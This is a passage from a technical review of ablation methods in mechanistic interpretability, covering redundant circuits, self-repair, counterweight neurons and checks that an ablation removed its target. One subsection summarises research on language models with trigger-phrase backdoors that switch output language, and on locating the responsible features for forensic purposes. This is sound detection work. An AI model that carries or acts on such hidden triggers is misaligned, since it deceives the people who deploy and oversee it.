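Small, separate contributions can also produce a low disruption rate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines SAE features in layer 9 of GPT-2 that each respond mainly when a particular name is the right answer to an IOI prompt. Ablating one of the top ten features lowered the margin by 0.67 on average on prompts where that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating fifteen such features at once left 98% of the answers right, and the paper concludes that the features contribute to the behaviour but are not necessary for it.

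This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. The average margin was 3.71 before ablation, so a drop of 0.67 would rarely change an answer. If the fifteen features respond to different names, ablating them all removes only one relevant feature from any prompt. A better test would ablate every feature that represents "Mary" on prompts where the answer is "Mary".

Redundancy may extend to whole circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a second IOI circuit while penalising overlap with the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each gave the right name on every test prompt with all other edges set to zero. The researchers argue that such redundancy is part of the model's normal operation, not a reaction to ablation. They also found a circuit of three edges and, for each edge, another good circuit without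 it.

But the two large circuits don't behave like branches of an OR gate. Removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to chance for a choice between two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both, or edges outside both circuits may interfere with the remaining circuit. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal damages performance. Each circuit is both sufficient and necessary by the usual tests, so a second sufficient circuit doesn't guarantee a low disruption rate for the first.

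### Overlap between features in Geneformer

Geneformer is a transformer trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million single cells, with genes in place of words. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated SAE features in this model one, two and three at a time. The experiment used eight groups of three features, drawn from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven of the groups came from a single biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov measured how each ablation changed features in layer 17 across 200 cells, expressed each change in standard deviations, and calculated

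ratio = |joint effect| / sum of |single effects|

The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects would be 1 if the effects added up. It averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same process. If the features had equal effects when ablated alone, a second ablation would add about 48% of its separate effect and a third only about 29%. Kendiukhov found almost no synergy, since the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases.

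The low ratios mean that the features' effects overlap, so each ablation alone already does much of the damage. Kendiukhov interprets the ratios as redundancy, with each feature carrying a sufficient copy of the same information. But if each Geneformer feature could replace the others, as in an OR gate, the interaction would have the opposite sign. Single ablations would do little, and joint ablations would do more than the sum of the single effects. In the worked example, the ratio is 1 for the ADDER gate, 0.5 for the AND gate, and undefined for the OR gate, whose single effects are zero. The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 also doesn't require a new kind of redundancy among triples, since a pure AND gate's ratio would fall from one half to one third.

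Chains of features are a likely cause. In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov found that a DNA damage feature in layer 0 drives another in layer 5, which in turn drives a cell division feature in layer 17. Ablating the first lowered the second by 3.84 standard deviations, and ablating the second lowered the third by 2.66. If a researcher ablates both earlier features, the second ablation partly repeats the effect of the first. The study also found that 80% of the significant effects were reductions in later features, which Kendiukhov took as a sign that the features carry necessary information rather than redundant copies.

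The formula itself may also lower the ratio. Two ablations that push a later feature in opposite directions add up in the denominator, which ignores direction, but cancel in the numerator. Also, a feature's strength can't fall any further once it reaches zero. The experiment didn't measure changes in Geneformer's predictions, so it gives no disruption rate.

### A backdoor that depends mostly on one feature

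Some behaviours do seem to rely on a single feature. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors, hidden behaviours that a specific input triggers. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the models' activations and ranked features by how well they distinguished prompts with the phrase from other text. They then ablated up to ten of the highest-ranked features, first together and then one at a time. The table gives the drop in the share of 100 prompts that the model continued in the target language:

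| Model, language and layer | SAE training text | Best single feature | All selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, German, layer 15 | Extra backdoor examples | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8B, French, layer 15 | Extra backdoor examples | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8B, French, layer 15 | Ordinary mix | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1B, German, layer 12 | Ordinary mix | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 8B, French, layer 26 | Ordinary mix | 0.20 | 0.06 |

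In most cases where joint ablation worked, one feature accounted for most of the effect. Joint ablation had its largest advantage over ablating a single feature on the 1B model's German backdoor. In the last row, ablating the whole set had less effect than ablating one of its features, which is another case where the disruption rate doesn't rise with the number of features removed.

These results come from a backdoor whose signal has a bottleneck. Earlier work on the 8B model had found that the French signal passes through the last token of the trigger phrase, and Antoun and colleagues used this finding to decide where to look for features. A behaviour that a model learns from many varied examples may have no such bottleneck.

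The SAEs also make this result more likely. The strongest effects at layer 15 came from SAEs trained to use about one active feature per token, which makes it hard for several features to share the signal. Antoun and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and left out the error term, so information missing from the reconstruction could not help preserve the behaviour. They also trained residual stream SAEs with about five active features per token at that layer, but the reconstruction alone reduced the rate of language switching to between 0% and 33%, too low for a valid ablation test. It is therefore unclear whether one feature would still dominate in a less sparse SAE. Choosing the best of up to ten features on the same 100 prompts probably also inflates the single-feature figures slightly.

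### Concentrating a behaviour in fewer connections

Further training can make individual connections matter more. *Circuit Condensation* starts with all of a model's connections and repeatedly removes the 30% with the smallest estimated effects. After each cut, it trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit matches the original model's outputs as closely as possible. If accuracy on the task falls by more than 0.05, or the model becomes more than 5% worse at predicting general text, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

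On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced a circuit with 58 edges and 24 heads, whereas an equally accurate circuit in the original model needed 256 edges and 61 heads. The condensed circuit kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backup heads.

The experimenter then switched off each edge of a circuit in turn and counted those whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. The medians over eight models were:

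| Task | Condensed circuit | Circuit of equal accuracy in the untouched model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 15% | 0% |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 12% | 0% |
| Verb agreement | 4% | 0% |
| Python documentation | 3% | 0% |

The original circuits could still have been necessary despite the zeros, because a test of single edges can detect little when a behaviour is spread over hundreds of connections. Even after condensation, 85% of the IOI edges failed the test, although removing the whole circuit reduced accuracy to chance.

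Some of the increase probably comes from size alone, since each edge in a smaller circuit tends to carry more of the behaviour. Among condensed circuits with at most eight edges, the median share of edges that mattered individually was 100%. The training also changes the model, so an edge that is necessary afterwards may have been dispensable before. Condensation can therefore show that a compact version of the behaviour is possible, but claims about the original model still require ablations in that model.

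Smaller circuits make more thorough tests practical. Ablating edges in pairs revealed at least one interaction in every circuit tested, and 87% of the strong pair effects were smaller than the sum of the two edges' separate effects, as in Geneformer. One explanation is that the first ablation removes most of the margin and leaves little for the second to remove. Nineteen circuits were small enough to test every possible subset of their edges. Eleven of these needed every edge, while one had 12 edges when 3 would have been enough.

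## Self-repair after an ablation

A model can also offset an ablation while it is still processing the same prompt, without any change to its weights. Some later components change their outputs in response to the ablation, which pushes the answer back towards what it was. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from an OR gate, where both branches already carry the information in the intact model.

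### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Ablating all three name movers caused a surprisingly small drop of 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

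*Conditional Co-Ablation* remeasured the effect in 2026. Its baseline logit difference was 2.57, compared with 3.56 in the original study, so the studies' raw numbers are not directly comparable.

| | Intact model | Three name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |

The drop of 0.28 is about 11% of the baseline. Removing the eight backup heads as well caused a drop 1.9 times as large as the sum of the drops from removing the eleven heads one at a time.

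The experimenters also tested whether the backup heads' response kept the drop small. They removed the name movers again, but this time held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. The backup heads also contributed more with each additional name mover removed, while matched random heads hardly changed.

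### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair, since it trains a network to cope with missing parts. But *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which counts against dropout as a general explanation. The model was a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, tested on prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. It had to name, for example, the sport that Honus Wagner played.

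The study measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the logit of the model's top token and by how far that logit fell when the experimenters replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. In most layers, this ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to lower the logit by at least as much, because it also deprives later layers of input.

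The experimenters found two reasons for the gap by looking at individual prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLP blocks that had been lowering that logit also lowered it less after the ablation. The experimenters named the first change after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when its old ones were cut off, although the compensation was usually only partial.

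### Measuring the repair of a single head

The Chinchilla experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. They used a million tokens of The Pile, a large training dataset, for the Pythia models and the smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer tokens for others. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token:

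self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it reduces that contribution to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is a net figure, since some later components may have worked worse without the head's output while others partly made up for the combined loss. If self-repair is negative for a head that had been helping, Rushing and Nanda call it breakage.

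Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many attention heads in later layers across several model families, looking mainly at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the whole direct effect on another, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

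Rushing and Nanda also observed the IOI backup heads moving names on general text when nothing was ablated, so "backup" describes only what these heads do on IOI sentences. They speculate that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. They note that this does not seem to happen for all heads. Induction heads, for instance, do not seem to be repaired in this way.

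### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Some self-repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Before the final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, a normalisation step divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length as a vector. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution counts for more. If nothing else responds,

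change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct token has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. By the definition above, a rescaling of only 2% has produced 0.19 of self-repair.

The amount of repair depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Averaged across many layers, the repair due to normalisation was about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda calculated this figure by limiting each token's share to between 0% and 100%, and treat it as a rough indication.

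Rescaling affects the margin more than the disruption rate. The final normalisation multiplies all the contributions to the logits by the same positive factor. Apart from any fixed offset in the final step, this can change the size of the gap between "Mary" and "John" but not which name is ahead. Rescaling can therefore make a drop in the margin look smaller, but it can't explain why an answer stays right when the remaining contributions favour the wrong one.

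### Neurons that oppose an earlier head

In the second mechanism, a later component stops opposing the ablated one, as appeared to happen in Chinchilla's late MLP blocks. Suppose an early head adds x to a token's logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting 0.7x, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x, and the self-repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

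They looked for such neurons in the last MLP block of several models. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before that block and found the neuron that compensated most for the ablation on each token. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. A few neurons could have large effects. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

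Different neurons did this on different prompts. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Choosing the largest response on each token makes self-repair look simpler than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons changed by small but noticeable amounts, and many of these changes cancelled out.

### Every ablation as a dose

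In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a simpler explanation than this history suggests. An ordinary ablation compares only the intact model with the ablated one, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to that signal. Telling them apart requires varying the signal by degrees.

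They did this with factual statements that a model has to judge true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families on 478 to 598 pairs per model, all of which the model judged correctly. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's activation with its activation from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total margin between right and wrong verdicts.

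Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. If m is the midpoint of the two, then replacing the activation with any value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a(x′) − a(x))

Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Several familiar interventions on the true statement then fall on one scale:

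| Intervention | Value v | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | 1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.5 |

Only the midpoint of the two activations removes the signal exactly. In this example, zero ablation reverses the signal, and by more than the partner's activation would. The same replacement can give a very different dose on another pair. If the two activations were 3.2 and 2.8, replacing the first with 3.5 would give a dose of 2.5, so an ablation meant to remove the signal would strengthen it. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from a balanced pool of true and false statements left the signal in place about half the time and reversed it about half the time.

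If later components respond in proportion to the dose, and the dose varies from prompt to prompt, their responses will vary too, which could make self-repair look noisy.

### Counterweights and relays

To measure the response, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and then intervened on one later direction. A direction here is a neuron, or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP block. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin this removed. The result, E, is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found that

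E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no true-or-false signal. The slope γ measures how the contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if its slope is negative, because it works against the core's signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, because it passes the signal on.

Two neurons in Mistral illustrate what a negative slope can mean:

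| Neuron | own | γ | E at λ = 1 (intact) | E at λ = 0 (signal removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8773 in layer 31 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 |
| Neuron 4907 in layer 24 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 |

After the signal is removed, neuron 8773 still pushes against the right verdict, but less strongly. An ablation study could record this 0.40 rise in its contribution as compensation. At a dose of −1, its contribution is about zero. Some other counterweights become helpful at that dose because the core now pushes toward the wrong verdict, so opposing it supports the right one.

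Neuron 4907 looks more like a dormant backup. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model but supports the right verdict once the signal is removed. On the linear account, its own contribution and its opposition to the core were both present from the start and cancelled out, so removing the signal does not switch this neuron on either.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold. The criterion covers only the slope, so the 68 responses were not necessarily all straight lines.

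The weights also partly predicted the size of the slope. The more closely the core's output aligned with the weights a direction uses to read the residual stream, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any ablation. But the alignment doesn't show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicted the direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope.

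### How well the line fits

A component that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal weakens enough and then rise, while a proportional response should change steadily. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, with a shared slope and separate intercepts for true and false statements. They then ran the experiment at 0.5 and −0.5 without refitting the lines. The median error was 9% of each direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new results, depending on the model.

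The new doses lie between the old ones, so almost any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements fitted about four times as closely as the line, and a quadratic curve fitted about six times as closely. The test therefore supports a gradual response rather than a strictly linear one. It also scores averages over hundreds of statements, which could rise gradually even if a neuron switched on at a different dose for each statement. Many of the counterweights measurably opposed the right verdict before any intervention, which is better evidence against switching.

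The responses usually level off beyond a dose of −1, so the line does not apply to ablations that overshoot the partner's activation. The evidence also comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the models as a whole. They accept that their results do not rule out the possibility that a component with no coupling to the core in the intact model becomes active after an ablation.

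Ahmad and colleagues attribute much less to normalisation than Rushing and Nanda did. In their audit of one strongly responding neuron in each of three models, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution. The two findings are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced one activation with another, which need not shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a head's output often does. They say that the audit does not carry over to deletion. On the IOI task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* fixed the normalisation factors at their values in the intact model and found that the backup heads still showed about 80% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling was a minor part of the response there too.

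### The counterweight account on IOI

Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and 300 pairs of IOI sentences with the names swapped. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these followed the line, and all were counterweights. They included name mover 10.0 and five heads that the study lists as backups.

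Head 10.7, one of the two heads in the circuit that work against the right answer, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13. Earlier research had shown that 10.7 suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting, so it makes sense that the head suppresses "Mary" less when the name movers stop promoting that token. Of the three remaining heads, two did not respond measurably. The third, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled 10.7, which suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7.

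"Counterweight" is a slightly misleading name for the backup heads because it describes only the slope. A head can have a negative slope and still support the right answer at every dose. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers raised the eight backup heads' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. A standing coupling could explain the increase, but the contribution was positive both before and after the removal, so the heads together were also supporting the right name.

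### How a counterweight differs from a second copy

The distinction matters for necessity because a counterweight need not know the answer. Suppose a head's signal adds 2 to the margin and the intact margin is 3. In the table, the second component is either a counterweight that subtracts 1.4 while the head is active, a backup that adds 1.4 only when the head is gone, or a second copy in an OR gate, where the margin gains the same 2 whether one copy sends the signal or both do:

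| Second component | Intact | Head removed | Second component removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Backup | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Second copy | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With either the counterweight or the backup, removing the head lowers the margin by 0.6 and the answer stays right. The head and the counterweight together contributed only 0.6, so the remaining margin of 2.4 comes from other parts of the model, and removing the counterweight as well changes nothing. In the other case, the backup supplies 1.4 of the remaining 2.4 by taking over part of the head's work. The second copy, unlike either of these, doesn't need to respond to the ablation, because it was already sending the same signal and one copy is enough for the full 2.

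A head that only opposes a signal can at most stop subtracting once that signal is gone. The IOI backup heads did more, contributing 1.68 towards the right name after the ablation. Some of the self-repair on IOI may well come from heads reducing their opposition, especially head 10.7, but the backup heads also provide another route to the answer.

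## Checking that an ablation removed what it was meant to remove

A backup head or a second copy of the information can explain why a model's answer stays the same after an ablation, but only if the ablation removed the information it targeted. Researchers should check this before they treat a low disruption rate as evidence of redundancy.

### Refitting the probe

The most direct check is to look for the information again after the ablation. Researchers often choose what to delete by training a linear probe to predict some property from a layer's activations. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, deleting it means replacing each activation h with

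h′ = h − (h·w)w

The old probe can't work on h′, because the deletion removes the only direction it uses. A new probe trained on h′ shows whether the property is still readable from other directions.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ran this test on small four-layer networks: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks. Each type learned three tasks. In the parity task, the network outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the bracket task, it outputs the number of open brackets. In the third, it tracks the combined result of a series of permutations.

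The refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every combination of network and task that Jiang tested. For Mamba on parity, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after. In a further run with four training seeds per combination, accuracy changed by more than 0.02 in only two of 60 networks, and only one of those changes was substantial. For tasks with more than two answers, the probe uses several directions, and deleting all of them at once didn't remove the information either.

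The effect on the tasks themselves varied widely. Deleting the probe's direction cost the networks close to a third of their accuracy on the bracket task, but at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. Jiang explains how both results can occur with a layer that stores a yes-or-no property y in two coordinates, so that h = (y, y). Suppose the probe happens to use the first coordinate. Deleting it gives h′ = (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate without any loss. The effect on the answer depends on which coordinate the later layers read:

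| Later layers read | First deleted | Second deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Only the second | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Either one | Right | Right | Wrong |

A refitted probe succeeds after either single deletion in all three rows, but only the last row shows redundancy. In the other two, one copy is readable but the model never uses it. Real models may also contain unused copies. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a language model in which a linear probe could detect the moral framing of a prompt, although that information had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

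As Jiang concludes, a small drop doesn't show whether the model needs y. Jiang concludes the same about a large drop, but a large drop can still show that the model needs the deleted direction if the deletion did no other damage. That may be enough for a claim about one component.

### Deleting every readable direction

To remove y itself, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, an existing method that repeats the deletion. The researcher fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then deletes all the collected directions while the model runs and measures the loss on the task, expressed as

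relative drop = (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A relative drop of 0.71 from 98% on a task with two answers would leave accuracy at about 64%. Jiang compared each result with the drop from deleting a random subspace of the same size. The table gives averages over four seeds for some of the small networks and for two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. Chance accuracy is 50% for parity and 9.1% for brackets.

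| Model and task | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy afterwards | Relative drop | Drop with random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 51.7% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, parity | 96 | 65.6% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 | 31.4% | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
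| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Deleting a single direction barely reduced the small networks' performance on parity, while deleting the whole readable subspace eliminated most of the ability in nearly all of them. The small drops therefore occurred because the single-direction ablation removed too little.

The large drops on parity are not very surprising, because Jiang made most of these deletions in or near the last layer, and the probe's target was the task's answer. Deleting everything that linearly predicts the answer just before the output step is almost certain to ruin performance. This makes the earlier failure more striking, because the answer has to pass through the last layer, yet deleting the probe's direction there did little. The bracket task is a better test of necessity, since the small transformer's answer was already readable after its first layer.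 Deleting 32 directions there gave a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace.

With 100 directions, the random subspace did serious damage too, because the layer has only 128 dimensions. Researchers should therefore compare models at the same number of deleted directions. Random subspaces are also a fairly lenient control. Deleting 96 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, a quarter of the squared length of any given direction, so a weaker version of the signal usually survives. The control shows that the number of deleted directions doesn't explain the drop, but the chosen directions may also have carried other information the model needed.

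In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the 0.71 and 0.89 as lower bounds on the damage complete removal would do. These figures also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

Even when every linear probe fails, the information may survive in a nonlinear form. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they match. A logistic regression probe would learn weights of zero and perform at chance, but a small network could compute the property. This may have happened in one of Jiang's experiments, where deleting 23 directions in the last layer of a small Mamba trained on parity reduced the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network still solved the task. No later layer could have recomputed the answer, so the output step must have used something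 the probe couldn't detect, perhaps the length of the activation vector, which affects the final normalisation.

Jiang found that a nonlinear probe was at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than a linear one at the key layers, but those probes used intact activations. An accurate linear probe shows that a linear copy of the information exists, but doesn't rule out other copies. Refitting a nonlinear probe after the deletion would be a stricter check, though it could still miss information in forms it hadn't learned to decode.

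### Reading and writing the same activations

The probe and the ablation must use the same activations, and software can make this easy to get wrong. A Mamba block returns its own output and the earlier residual stream separately. A program that stores only the residual stream is one block behind, and Jiang found that the stored vector differed from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the model and by more than 90% at either end. In Pythia, the last vector in the standard list of layer activations has already gone through the final normalisation, so it isn't the last layer's direct output.

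This mistake affected an earlier version of Jiang's analysis, in which deleting the probe's direction seemed not to matter at any layer of the pretrained Mamba. Once the probe and the ablation used the same activations, deleting the direction at layer 19 reduced relative accuracy on the bracket task by 46%. A simple safeguard is to read the probed activation again during the ablated run and confirm that its component along w is zero.

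The activations should also vary enough along the deleted direction for its removal to matter. Researchers usually divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, so they must divide the probe's weights by the same numbers to get the direction in the original activations. Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives them equal weight. The converted direction is proportional to (0.1, 10), almost entirely along the coordinate that hardly varies. The variance along this direction is about 0.02, compared with an average of about 50 along a random direction. Deleting it therefore barely changes the activations, regardless of how the model uses them.

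For the pretrained Mamba on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random direction does on average. Deleting it reduced relative accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang rightly discounts this result, because the same model lost 0.89 when he deleted the larger subspace. He interprets single-direction results only when the direction carries at least three times the variance of random ones.

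Jiang also warns against ablating the layer where the probe scores highest. On the bracket task, several layers tied at 100%, and small differences between seeds decided which one came first. In the small Mamba, layer 2 came first for two seeds, and deletion there caused a relative drop of 0.12 to 0.14. Layer 3 came first for the other two, and deletion there caused no drop. Averaging the four results would make a difference between layers look like a difference between trained models. He recommends using the earliest layer whose probe score is within half a percentage point of the best.

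### Token positions and the ceiling test

An ablation can completely remove information from one token after attention has copied it to another, as Chanin and colleagues found when they ablated first-letter features late in Gemma 2 2B. Tanyel and Ayvaz give another example, in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using pairs of film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, replacing the activation at either word with its value from the other review moved the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer. By layer 10, replacing the activation at the verb produced only about a tenth of the total effect. A researcher who ablated the verb's position at layer 10 might wrongly conclude that the answer hardly depends on the verb.

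To catch this fault, researchers can repeat the ablation at earlier layers and other positions, and then at every position at once. Ablating every position leads to what is sometimes called a ceiling test. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives information about the prompt only through the residual stream from the previous layer. If a researcher replaces that stream at every position with its values from a corrupted prompt of the same length, the output must match the corrupted prompt's output exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for any layer, provided the positions line up. Replacing only a layer's attention or MLP output isn't enough, because the residual stream carries earlier information past both.

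If the outputs don't match, the code is wrong. For example, later layers might still be using attention keys and values stored from the intact run. If the outputs do match, the test also gives a reference value for the disruption rate. If the corrupted IOI prompts use three unrelated names, replacing everything might change only about half the answers. A disruption rate of 40% for a circuit would then be close to what a complete replacement achieves.

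The name "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because replacing part of a layer can have a larger effect than replacing all of it. In Pythia-410M, swapping the activations at the adjective and verb in layers 14 and 15 moved the answer 120% to 122% as far as changing the input did. Mixing activations from two prompts can push the answer further than either prompt would alone.

### Models with known circuits

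The ceiling test can't show that a method works on a small circuit. To test that, a researcher needs a positive control, a model in which ablating a particular circuit should definitely change the answer. One option is a transformer compiled from a short program with a tool called Tracr, like those Shi and colleagues tested.

However, compiled models are unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings from them may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training new transformers to follow known circuits. Of its 86 models, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

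During training, the model is rewarded for responding as the program would when the activation of a circuit component is replaced with its value from another input. It is also penalised if replacing components outside the circuit changes its output. Without this penalty, some models gave the right answers while components outside the intended circuit still influenced their output. The 16 main models reached 100% on both requirements on held-out inputs.

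Models that implement a known program through a known circuit are useful for diagnosing a low disruption rate. Replacing a circuit component changes the output whenever the program implies it should, so no hidden second route can preserve the original answer. If an ablation has little effect where the program implies a change, the ablation is at fault. Ablating components outside the circuit provides a negative control. The IOI model is especially convenient because its circuit has a duplicate token step, an S-inhibition step and a name mover step, but no backup heads.

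The specially trained models have realistic features. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated the components that Conmy and colleagues' search had rejected, the resulting accuracy of these models matched that of naturally trained models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. The collection can also separate good search methods from poor ones. Conmy and colleagues' search clearly outperformed a method that trains a mask over whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was competitive with Conmy and colleagues' search, but plain EAP did badly.

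The training penalises components outside the circuit only for changing the output when their activations are exchanged, so they may still contribute a constant. Zero ablation could remove that constant and break the behaviour, wrongly suggesting that these components belong to the circuit. Each model performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition, so success here is only weak evidence that an SAE ablation would work in a language model.

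### Changing the answer through a dormant pathway

An ablation can also fail in the opposite direction by breaking the behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the cases that Grant and colleagues call pernicious. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but dormant because it is always zero, so only the third carries the signal to the output.

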